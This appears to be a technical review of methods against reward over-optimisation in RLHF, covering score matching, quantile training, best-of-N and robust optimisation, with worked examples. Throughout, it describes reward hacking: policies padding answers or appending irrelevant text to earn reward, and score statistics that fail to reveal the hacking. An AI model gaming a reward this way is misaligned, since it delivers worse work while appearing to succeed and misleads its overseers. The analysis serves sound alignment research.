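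With a single score, the exact optimum of ξ-PPO is the policy closest to the reference policy among those whose average score equals the threshold. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(λ · score), up to a normalising constant, with λ chosen to give that average. This is also the optimum of ordinary KL-regularised training at beta = 1/λ, so setting the threshold amounts to choosing beta. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses ξ-PPO with one learned reward model as a baseline, and locates the proxy point with a gold model. With several scores, the thresholds also determine the relative weights, which are harder to set by hand. Moskovitz and colleagues think adjusting the weights during training matters too, because even the ideal weights may not lead to the right policy if they stay fixed.

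ξ-PPO constrains only averages, so individual answers can still have extreme scores. A string that scored one billion would raise the average by four points if it made up only four answers in a billion. RCfD penalises each answer before averaging, so such a string can only reduce the reward.

### Targets for chosen quantiles

An average can also look acceptable when a small share of answers is very bad. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, propose Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a developer specify an improvement at any quantile of the score distribution. A developer worried about rare harmful answers could ask for a higher 5th percentile on a harmlessness score and leave the median alone. Developers can set targets for several scores at once, and the method enforces them by adding terms to the ordinary reward. In tests on conversation and code generation, it significantly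 improved the chosen tails and maintained overall performance.

A quantile target creates different incentives from a target for a higher average. In the earlier list of ten reference scores, four are below 1. Suppose a developer wants no more than 10% of answers to score below 1, with the policy staying as close as possible to the reference policy. The exact solution makes every answer below 1 a quarter as likely and every other answer 1.5 times as likely. Answers scoring 1.1 and 9.5 get the same increase, so this target creates no incentive to pursue extreme scores.

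This calculation covers only the quantile target. Quantile-Guided Alignment extends standard RLHF, so it also rewards a higher average score, and raising a low quantile does not limit the rest of the distribution. The method was designed to reduce the number of very bad answers. To prevent over-optimisation as well, a developer would have to limit high scores in some other way, and the low quantiles would still depend on the reward model giving bad answers low scores.

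### The ceiling set by the demonstrations

The main objection to RCfD is that it discourages a model from surpassing its demonstrators, because an answer that really is better than the demonstration, and scores higher, loses reward. If demonstrations for a prompt vary in quality, the policy aims for their average score, so RCfD penalises it even for matching the best of them.

The film-review results suggest that this ceiling can be too low. The policy trained with beta = 0.1 scored half a point above the human reviews, and the judge rated its reviews at least as highly as the human ones on both measures. In the summarisation experiment, even maximising the score with no KL penalty did not lower the judge's ratings. A good reward model can evidently remain useful at scores some way above those of the demonstrations.

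Rita and colleagues' main argument for RCfD is that it is predictable. A developer can't tell what a given beta will do without running several expensive experiments. With RCfD, the developer can estimate in advance what scores the policy will earn by looking at the demonstrations, whatever the quality of the reward model. Rita and colleagues describe this as replacing parameter tuning with collecting demonstrations. They also point out that RCfD, unlike the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, needs no gold-standard measure of quality.

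This argument is good when nobody has a reliable measure of quality. A developer who sees only the reward model's scores cannot know that beta = 0.1 gives natural film reviews and beta = 0 gives unnatural ones. A target taken from human answers rules out the worst cases without that knowledge. The argument is weaker when a reliable measure is available, because the developer can use that measure to choose beta and may end up with a better policy.

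The method also makes only the policy's score predictable, not the quality of its answers. Moskovitz and colleagues found that setting the threshold 10% too high or too low reduced quality, and nothing ensures that demonstrations score close to the proxy point. Training stops too early if they score below it, and over-optimisation can begin before the policy reaches its target if they score above it. The second problem could happen when the demonstrators are much more capable than the policy and the policy can reach their scores only by exploiting the reward model.

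Developers can raise the limit on the policy's performance by collecting better demonstrations. Rita and colleagues suggest selecting the best examples from a larger dataset, asking annotators to mark high-quality answers, or sampling from a stronger model. The policy would then inherit any biases in the reward model's scores for those examples.

Another option is to change the penalty by making the reward the smaller of the answer's score and the demonstration's score, so that an answer would neither gain nor lose by exceeding the demonstration. With demonstrations scoring 2 or 6, the average reward would rise until the answer scored 6 and stay flat beyond that, so training would push the policy towards the best demonstration's score instead of the average. However, the reward would no longer push excessive scores back down.

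All these ceilings apply to the score. A policy could still write better answers than its demonstrators while earning the same score, but RCfD gives it no incentive to, because RCfD rewards all answers with that score equally.

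## Why matching scores does not determine which answers are chosen

A policy can meet RCfD's target with good or bad answers, and quantile training makes bad answers more common if the reward model ranks them at the top. Two invented examples show how much each weakness can reduce quality. Their figures are exact calculations, not experimental results.

### Answers with equal scores

Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a prompt as 1, 2 or 3. The reference policy's answers get these scores with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. At each score, 90% of the answers are sound and have a true quality equal to their score. The other 10% contain padding that raises their scores, and their true quality is 0. The average true quality of the reference policy's answers is therefore 1.53.

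A developer now trains the policy to match a higher target, in which the scores 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. All answers to a prompt that receive the same score form an equal-score set. The target determines how often the policy must choose from each set, but not which answers it chooses within the set. The table compares four policies that match the target exactly and differ only in how many of their answers contain padding.

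| Padded share at each score | Average quality | KL divergence for scores (nats) | KL divergence within equal-score sets (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 10%, as in the reference policy | 2.07 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.27 | 2.30 |

All four policies have identical score histograms, with an average score of 2.3. Any reward that depends only on the score therefore has the same average for all four, although their average quality ranges from 2.30 to 0.

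The table splits the KL divergence from the reference policy into two parts. An answer's probability is the probability of its score times the probability of that answer among all those with the same score. The logarithm of the up-weighting factor is therefore a sum of two terms, and averaging over the trained policy's answers gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL for scores + average KL within equal-score sets.

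One part of the KL divergence compares how often the two policies earn each score. For every policy that matches the target, it is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.27 nats. The other part compares which answers the two policies choose at a given score. For the policy that writes only padded answers, it is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. Matching the target does not limit this second part.

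The part within equal-score sets is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy keeps the reference policy's odds inside each set. Among all the policies that match the target, the closest to the reference policy is therefore

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · t(s)/p(s),

where s is the score of answer y, t(s) is the target share of that score and p(s) is its share under the reference policy. In the example, this policy multiplies the probabilities of answers scoring 1, 2 and 3 by 0.4, 1 and 2.5. It is the policy in the 10% row, with a quality of 2.07. A developer could also obtain it from ordinary KL-regularised training at beta = 1, by using log(t(s)/p(s)) as the score.

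A small change in which answers are chosen at each score can cancel the benefit. Once about a third of the answers at each score contain padding, average quality falls below the reference policy's 1.53. This change takes about 0.20 nats, less than the 0.27 nats needed to match the target.

Even though reward models output decimal numbers, a huge number of possible answers must share scores. A 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. An exact match between the score distributions therefore does not determine the whole policy, as it would if every answer had a unique score. Developers also compare distributions using limited samples, which cannot distinguish a policy whose answers score 3.10 from one whose answers score 3.11. In practice, an equal-score set includes all answers with nearly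 the same score.

Answers with the same score can differ greatly in quality. *GDRO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes images that all receive full marks from a program that checks whether the text in them is readable. In some, the text has taken over the image and most of the detail has disappeared. The program also scores some readable text too low, giving only 0.50 out of 1.0 to lettering that people can read but that slants too much for it.

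*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a case in which training changed which answers a language model gave among those with the same score. The model was trained on school maths problems with a reward that checked only the final answer, plus a bonus for variety. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which increased the bonus without affecting the correctness reward. The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response.

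### Summaries with matching scores and the wrong length

The summarisation experiment by Rita and colleagues shows a similar gap in an ordinary RLHF setting. They selected about 22,000 Reddit posts for which annotators had compared two machine-written summaries and were confident in their choice, and used the preferred summary as the demonstration. The policy was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project, and its training data included comparisons from the same Reddit dataset.

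The same Llama judge decided whether each summary was good (success), accurate (factuality), natural and verbose. The table gives the share of yes answers. The gap is the distance from the demonstrations' pooled scores, measured as in the other two experiments.

| | Average score | Gap | Tokens | Success | Factuality | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | – | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
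| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.86 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.03 | 0.70 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 0.87 | 133 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 3.84 | 0.08 | 128 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Maximising the score, beta = 0 | 5.64 | 0.45 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Maximising the score, beta = 0.12 | 3.92 | 0.09 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
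| RCfD | 4.17 | 0.04 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

RCfD's summaries scored almost the same as the demonstrations, averaging 4.17 against 4.14. Yet they averaged 138 tokens, more than three times the demonstrations' 40. Two other methods also came close to the target scores, but their summaries were far too long as well.

Most of the extra length came from the starting model, which already wrote 115 tokens on average. RCfD lengthened the summaries somewhat, and its objective did not push them to be shorter because long summaries could earn the target score. Shorter summaries could also earn high scores, since maximising the score without a KL penalty produced summaries of 95 tokens with an average score of 5.64.

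The drift is clearer when DPO follows fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's summaries started at 44 tokens, close to the demonstrations' length, and averaged 69 tokens after 200 training steps and 128 after 4,000. Over the same period, their average score moved towards that of the demonstrations. A developer watching only the score would have thought the policy was getting closer to the human-preferred summaries, even as it lost one of their most obvious features, their brevity.

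Rita and colleagues then added length as a second score.

| Scores used in training: reward model and length | Average score | Gap, averaged over both scores | Tokens | Success | Factuality | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, stopped early | 3.64 | 0.90 | 69.6 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Maximising a tuned weighted sum | 4.68 | 0.46 | 50.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
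| RCfD | 4.23 | 0.39 | 39.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

DPO cannot use the length score, so Rita and colleagues stopped its training at the checkpoint closest to the demonstrations on both measures. RCfD's summaries now averaged 39.4 tokens, and their verbosity rating fell from 0.87 to 0.40. The gap of 0.39 is not comparable with the earlier 0.04 because it also includes the mismatch in length.

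The two RCfD policies have similar average scores, 4.17 and 4.23, but one writes summaries 3.5 times as long as the other. Matching scores can therefore leave an important feature of the answers unmatched, as in the invented example. Unlike in that example, the longer summaries weren't obviously bad. The judge rated them at least as highly as the demonstrations for success, factuality and naturalness. Plain maximisation did not visibly over-optimise in this experiment either, which Rita and colleagues tentatively attribute to a good reward model, so the runs don't show RCfD failing to prevent over-optimisation.

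### Score statistics during reward hacking

Someone monitoring training might hope to detect bad answers from a change in the distribution of scores. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an image generator trained on four reward models at once. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP estimate human preferences.

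Human experts looked at images from successive stages of training and judged that reward hacking began at step 200. They attributed it to HPS, which produced over-saturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. The researchers generated 50 images for the same prompt at each stage and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, along with the KL divergence of the scores from a reference distribution. The table gives the mean and the KL divergence for two of the four models.

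| Training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS score | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean ICT score | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| KL divergence, HPS scores | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL divergence, ICT scores | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Ba and colleagues found no clear anomaly at step 200 in the mean or standard deviation of the scores from any of the four reward models. The mean HPS score even fell slightly, although exploiting HPS would be expected to raise it. The KL divergence jumped at step 200, but it did so for all four reward models, so it could not be used to identify the one responsible. It was also low again at step 300, when hacking had already begun.

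Differences between prompts make monitoring even harder. At step 300, the mean CLIP scores for three prompts were 0.14, 0.22 and 0.30. Since each training step uses different prompts, a change in the average score may reflect only a change in the prompts.

The images themselves were more informative. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, examples of the damage typical of each reward model. Its judgements then matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

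This evidence concerns monitoring rather than score matching, since the training did not aim for human scores. The comparison over time also covers only one prompt and has no measure of uncertainty. The evidence is a reason not to treat a normal-looking mean and standard deviation as proof that the outputs are sound, but other statistics of the scores might still reveal the problem.

### Errors in the ranking

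At the exact optimum of quantile training with a KL penalty, answers with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy. The method is still vulnerable to errors in how the reward model ranks answers.

Suppose that true quality equals the quantile score u up to 0.9, and is 0 above that. The reward model ranks nine tenths of the reference policy's answers perfectly, but it puts the worst tenth at the top. The exact optimum makes answers at quantile u more common in proportion to exp(u/beta), which gives these results:

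| | Average quantile score | Share of answers above the 90th percentile | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 10% | 0.405 |
| beta = 1 | 0.58 | 15% | 0.439 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.66 | 21% | 0.457 |
| beta = 0.2 | 0.81 | 40% | 0.429 |
| beta = 0.1 | 0.90 | 63% | 0.294 |

As beta decreases, the average quantile score keeps rising, but average quality peaks at about 0.460, near beta = 0.38, and drops below the reference level once beta is less than about 0.17. This is over-optimisation, and it occurs despite the conversion to quantiles and the cap on up-weighting.

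If only the top 1% of answers were bad, the decline would come later. Average quality would be about 0.81 under moderate optimisation (beta = 0.1) but only 0.36 under stronger optimisation (beta = 0.01), so a flaw that goes unnoticed at first can come to dominate as optimisation increases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assume that true quality and the score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and that the score is a function of true quality. They prove that rearranging which quality receives which score then leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The average quality can still change, because it weights the true quality at each score by the exponential density of quantile training, which gives errors near the top much more weight than errors near the bottom. In their calculations for several kinds of error, a reward model that ranked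 only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

They also consider a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers, and report that the win rate against the reference policy collapses as the KL divergence grows. How far it can fall depends on how many answers are reversed. If the model reverses the top tenth, their formula gives a quality that approaches 0.9 as beta approaches zero, because even the worst answer in that tenth is good. Reversing the top half lowers this limit to 0.5, the reference level. The error in the invented example is more harmful because it puts worthless answers at the top instead of slightly inferior ones.

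The true reward can decline even when scores are not extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a model with five possible outputs, where the score and the true reward never differ by more than 0.9. The reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs. Optimising the raw score with a penalty similar to the KL penalty raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Selecting for high scores without changing the model raises it to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10.

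### How quality depends on rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a curve Q(u), the average true quality of the answers at quantile u, to analyse best-of-n sampling. Since the quantile of the selected answer has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, the expected quality is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

They prove that if Q never falls as u increases, drawing more answers never reduces expected quality. In the invented example, Q does fall, dropping to 0 at u = 0.9, and the formula gives an expected quality of n/(n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ for best-of-n. This rises from 0.405 for a single answer to 0.492 for best-of-3, then falls to 0.285 for best-of-10.

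*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under conditions it describes as very general, true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as optimisation strengthens. Gui and colleagues' result allows more reversals if the quality curve has more. Suppose quality is 1 for quantiles between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality under best-of-n then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.07 at n = 30, and is close to 1 at n = 10,000. A developer therefore can't always predict what will happen at much larger values of n by testing a few small ones.

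Quality can start to fall as n grows even when the errors are normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, and Gui and colleagues analyse a simple case of this. In their case, the reward model's errors average zero for all answers but vary more for bad answers than for good ones. A few bad answers then receive very large positive errors, so most of the highest scores go to bad answers. In the limit of large n, best-of-n selects the worst answers. In one of the simulated settings where quality declined, rank accuracy reached 0.828, so a reward model can be reasonably accurate overall without being accurate among the highest-scoring answers.

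Real reward models make errors of this kind. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit the model. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. For one type of manipulation, hedge stripping, one model preferred it in only 21.4%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step answer to a maths problem that scored at the 99.8th percentile, although its result was wrong and it did not follow the required format. If that were its rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, quantile training at beta = 0.1 would make the answer 9.8 times as likely.

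Neither finding shows how often such errors make quality decline. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data with 32 answers per prompt from each of four models, covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for moderate optimisation, since quantile training at beta = 0.1 is close to best-of-10. But samples of 32 answers provide little evidence about much stronger optimisation, and the researchers warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

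In a separate test with 256 answers per maths problem, accuracy declined clearly when a reward model saw the answers without the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. With the questions included, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and there was no statistically supported decline. There was also no such decline when a placeholder replaced the missing question, which suggests that the unusual input format caused the failure, not the missing information alone.

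### When matching scores does help

A defender of score matching can reply that training is unlikely to produce a policy that writes only padded answers. If most of the reference policy's answers at each score are sound, and the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, matching a higher target improves quality. In the first example, the policy that matches the target while staying closest to the reference policy raises average quality from 1.53 to 2.07. Its average quality can be predicted by weighting the reference policy's average quality at each score by that score's share of the target.

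Score matching can avoid a ranking error that makes quantile training fail. If the demonstrations' scores in the second example are spread evenly between the reference policy's 80th and 90th percentiles, the closest policy that matches them has an average quality of 0.85. Quantile training can reach 0.460 at best. The matching policy does better because it leaves out the bad answers with the highest scores.

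Failures are rare in the public data, which supports this reply because it suggests that higher-scoring answers are usually better. *GARDO* offers some evidence on staying close to the reference policy. In one experiment, an image generator was trained to produce readable text. Without a KL penalty, its text score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but its rating on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With a penalty of weight 0.01, the text score reached only 0.86, but the HPSv3 rating was 9.89. Part of that advantage may come from weaker optimisation of the text score. Another run gives stronger evidence because it reached nearly the same text score as the unpenalised run, 0.91, with a higher HPSv3 rating of 9.22. That run penalised only about a tenth of the images, those with the most suspicious scores, and periodically updated the reference model.

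The reply depends on how little the policy shifts within equal-score sets. In the first example, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats within the sets limits the padded share to about 14%. The limit rises to 26% at 0.1 nats and about 50% at 0.5 nats. RCfD uses no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective enforces such a limit. If the policy starts padding because that is the easiest way to raise a low-scoring answer to the target, training will reinforce the padding.

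A demonstration may also be excellent even if the reference policy's own answers with the same score are not. In the second example, all the policy's answers at its 95th percentile score are worthless, so matching a demonstration with that score would reduce average quality to 0, even for the policy closest to the reference. In the summarisation experiment, the starting model's summaries were already nearly three times too long on average, so staying close to that model would not have been a reliable way to shorten them.

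Keeping the reference policy's odds between answers with equal scores stops padded answers from becoming more common among them, but it also stops unusually good answers from becoming more common. If 1% of the reference policy's answers at some score are better than the rest in a way that the reward model does not measure, they will still make up only 1% of the answers at that score after training. *GARDO* treats it as a defect that when two images have equal scores, the one that was much rarer before training remains much rarer afterwards.

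## Controlling the choice of answers with further constraints

Matching a target distribution of scores doesn't determine which of several equally scored answers a policy gives. Developers can narrow the options by adding further scores, by specifying a distribution over whole answers, or by limiting how far the policy departs from the reference policy. But if the reward model ranks bad answers above good ones, developers need new evidence about quality to correct the ranking.

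### Matching several scores

Adding length as a second score cut the RCfD summaries from 138 tokens to 39. Each new score splits the equal-score sets into smaller ones, because two answers have to match on every score to count as equal. But the developer has to know what to measure, and many features remain unmeasured. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so even if each score could distinguish a million levels, it would take at least 75 scores to give every answer its own combination.

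Matching several scores one at a time also leaves their combinations unconstrained. Suppose half of the demonstrations for some set of questions are right and half sound confident. The table compares these demonstrations with two policies.

| Share of answers (%) | Confident and right | Confident but wrong | Unsure but right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
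| Policy A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Policy B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In every row, 50% of the answers are right and 50% are confident, so both policies match the demonstrations on each feature. But confident demonstrations are usually right, while 80% of policy B's confident answers are wrong.

RCfD would have this weakness if it just added up the squared differences for the two scores, because the expected total depends on each score's mean and variance, not on how the two vary together.

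A developer can fix this case by matching a third feature, whether an answer is both confident and right. Setting its frequency to 40% also determines the other three entries. But the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. Twenty such features have 20 separate frequencies and 190 pairs, but specifying how often every combination occurs takes 1,048,575 numbers, which can't be estimated reliably from a few thousand demonstrations.

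### Setting the frequencies of chosen features

RCfD also has no term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy when several policies meet the target. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) includes one in its method, generation with distributional control. The method takes a list of features and a target average for each. The goal is the policy that has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy among all those that meet the targets.

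*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of a model that should write biographies only of scientists, half of them women. The first requirement applies to every text, but the second applies only to the collection as a whole, so a reward that scores each text separately can't express it.

If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features, the best policy has the form

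π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …) / Z,

where the weights λ make the averages come out right. For a requirement on every text, the weight becomes infinite, which simply removes the texts that fail. Suppose that 2% of the reference policy's biographies are of scientists, and a tenth of those are of women. The best policy drops the other 98%. Among the rest, it makes biographies of women 5 times as common and those of men 0.56 times as common, so λ for the second feature is log 9, or about 2.2. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.4 nats, of which 3.9 come from the restriction to scientists.

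To find the weights, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the reference policy, reweight it by the exponential factor, and adjust λ until the reweighted averages approach the targets. They stop when the squared distance falls below 0.01, which for a single feature allows an error of up to ten percentage points. They then train a policy to reproduce the reweighted distribution. They sample texts from a proposal policy, which is at first the reference policy, and weight each text in proportion to its target probability divided by its proposal probability. Whenever the trained policy gets closer to the target distribution than the proposal is, they use it as the new proposal.

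Score matching is a special case of this framework. If each possible score has its own feature, and that feature's target is the share of answers that should get the score, the solution is the closest matching policy from the padding example.

For any other policy c that meets the targets, Khalifa and colleagues give the identity

KL(c ‖ π₀) = KL(c ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the movement needed to meet the targets, and KL(c ‖ π) is any movement beyond that. In the table above, suppose that confidence and correctness are unrelated under the reference policy. Setting both frequencies to 50% then leads to policy A, because separate weights for the two features leave them unrelated. Policy B also meets the targets but is 0.19 nats further from the reference policy, so distributional control rules it out. Neither policy has the link between confidence and correctness found in the demonstrations.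 To reproduce that link, the developer has to add the combination of the two as a feature.

The features usually come from classifiers, which make mistakes. If half of the 2% of biographies that pass as scientists' are really of someone else, restricting the policy to accepted texts raises the share of these mistakes from 1% of the reference policy's output to 50% of the final policy's. In experiments with GPT-2, the method was better than the baselines at balancing all-or-nothing requirements against staying close to the original model. Those experiments counted a requirement as met whenever the classifier accepted the text, so they didn't measure the effect of the classifier's mistakes.

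### Matching a distribution over whole answers

A perfect text-level match fixes the probability of every answer, so in principle it leaves no freedom in the choice of answers. The source of the target distribution then matters most.

Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the target of ordinary KL-regularised training, its exact optimum, as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior distribution over answers, and exp(score/beta) is the evidence from the reward model. On this reading, training at beta = 0.1 treats a single score as if ten independent sources had each given it, so any error in the score also counts ten times.

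Reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy ‖ target), which penalises the policy for producing answers that are rare under the target. In distributional control, Khalifa and colleagues instead minimise KL(target ‖ policy), which penalises the policy for giving too little probability to answers that are common under the target. Both objectives lead to the same policy if it can match the target exactly. If it can't, the first tends to concentrate probability on some of the target's answers, and the second tends to spread it too widely.

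Preference matching, the method from the 2024 paper on algorithmic bias, avoids counting the evidence ten times because its target is proportional to exp(score), but it still reproduces the reward model's errors. Suppose 70% of careful readers would choose a sound answer over a padded one, but the reward model gives the padded answer an undeserved extra point, which puts it 0.15 points ahead. If these are the only two answers, a policy that matches the predicted preferences perfectly writes the padded one 54% of the time, instead of the 30% that readers' preferences imply. KL-regularised training at beta = 0.1 would write it 82% of the time if the two started out equally likely.

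When answers are long, a target proportional to exp(score) also has the problem that gibberish far outnumbers sensible text. With 20 sensible choices for each token, there are about 10¹³⁰ sensible answers of 100 tokens, against 10⁴⁵⁰ possible strings. Even if all the gibberish scored 100 points lower than the sensible answers, it would have almost all of the target's probability. In practice the target needs some restriction to natural text, and the paper proposes a conditional version of the method to do this.

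*FlowRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason, restores the reference policy to the target. Its target is the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, the same form as the KL-regularised optimum. A small additional network learns the normalising constant, whereas QRPO calculates it from quantiles. The method is meant to keep several ways of solving a problem in use, since reward maximisation tends to settle on the dominant one. This is useful, but a faulty solution that earns full reward is as much a part of the target as a sound one.

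The alternative is to fine-tune on demonstrations, which imitates human text and so avoids the reward model and its errors. A perfect match would reproduce every feature of the demonstrations, including the link between confidence and correctness, but also the demonstrators' mistakes. In practice the match is far from perfect, because a dataset contains only a tiny sample of what people might have written. In the summarisation experiment, fine-tuning on demonstrations produced summaries of nearly the same length as the human ones, but the judge still rated them well below the human ones.

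### Choosing at random from the best candidates

A developer who has to keep the reward model can limit how strongly its ranking affects the output. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse this for best-of-N sampling. They define the reward model's error, ε, as how often its ranking of two answers drawn from the reference policy differs from their ranking by true quality. If the answers are tied in only one of the rankings, that counts as half a disagreement. They measure success by the true win rate against the reference policy.

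Their benchmark is some better policy that a developer would like to equal, the comparator. Up to constants, best-of-N falls short of the comparator's win rate by at most

N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε).

The first term is the loss from reward model errors, which grows with the number of candidates because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. The second is the loss from missing the comparator's answers. E_M is the average, over the reference policy's answers, of the amount by which the comparator's up-weighting factor exceeds M. If the comparator produces only the best 1% of the reference policy's answers, it up-weights them by a factor of 100, so E₁₀ is 0.01 · 90 = 0.9 and E₁₀₀ is zero.

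Sriraman and Block also prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring answers can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor in general. This supports best-of-N, but only with a well-chosen N. To let N grow safely, they propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top N/M. The shortfall is then at most about

E_M + M · ε + 1/N,

so extra samples no longer increase the cost of errors. The rule is the quantilizer from before, with q = 1/M, and it has the same cap on up-weighting.

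They describe the rule as eliminating reward hacking, by which they mean that performance doesn't decay as N grows. It can still be poor if M is too large. Take the earlier example in which the reward model ranks nine tenths of the answers perfectly and puts a worthless tenth at the top. For large N, a calculation gives these true win rates:

| Selection | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|
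| Random choice from the top half (M = 2) | 65% |
| Random choice from the top fifth (M = 5) | 50% |
| Random choice from the top tenth (M = 10) | 5% |
| Best-of-N | 5% |

Choosing from the top half is clearly better than best-of-N and stays at 65% however many answers the developer draws, but choosing from the top tenth is no better than best-of-N. The developer still needs evidence about true quality to pick M.

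The bound gives little help with that choice unless the reward model is very accurate. In this example ε is 0.185, so the error term M · ε is 0.37 at M = 2 and exceeds 1, the largest possible win rate, at M = 6. Competing with a comparator that produces only the best 1% of answers requires M = 100, and the error term is then 0.01 only if the reward model misjudges one pair in 10,000. The reward models described so far disagree with human labels on roughly a fifth of pairs or more, although some of that disagreement comes from noise in the labels.

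A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, so a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison. Huang and colleagues earlier found best-of-N suboptimal when the goal is a high average reward and the reward model has a small squared error. Sriraman and Block's work is consistent with that result. They argue that win rate is usually the more meaningful goal because reward models learn from comparisons, but for rare and severe harms the average matters more.

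### Training against the worst plausible reward

Capping every answer's up-weighting factor does not account for how well the reward model tracks quality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume the developer knows the correlation ρ between the score and true quality among the reference policy's answers. Many reward functions have that correlation with the score, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them.

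Rescale the score and true quality so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let S be the trained policy's average score, and let χ² be the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, where w is the up-weighting factor. If the policy writes only answers that the reference policy could also write, its true improvement is at least

ρ · S − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − S²).

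Liu and colleagues state this for the states and actions of a general reinforcement learning problem. For a language model, a state can be a prompt and an action can be a whole answer.

The second term helps with the problem of equal scores because it penalises a policy for changing the proportions of answers that score the same. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers score +1 and half score −1. A policy that writes only the +1 answers, in their original proportions, has S = 1 and χ² = 1, so the second term vanishes and the guaranteed improvement is ρ. If the policy writes only half of the +1 answers, perhaps the padded ones, S is still 1, but χ² rises to 3, and at ρ = 0.4 the guarantee falls from 0.4 to −0.9.

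In the example with the worthless top tenth, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.5. For a policy that samples from the top half, the formula guarantees an improvement of about zero, while the true improvement is 0.55 standard deviations. For a policy that samples from the top tenth, it allows a loss of 1.44 standard deviations, almost exactly the true loss. A reward model with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore fail badly on the highest-scoring answers, which justifies a cautious method, though this caution means forgoing some improvement when the reward model's errors are less harmful.

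Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a χ²-based penalty from the score. The table gives the RLHF results, rescaled so that the reference policy has a value of zero.

| | Gold reward | Proxy score | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
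| ORPO | 8.30 | 0.63 | −1.84 |
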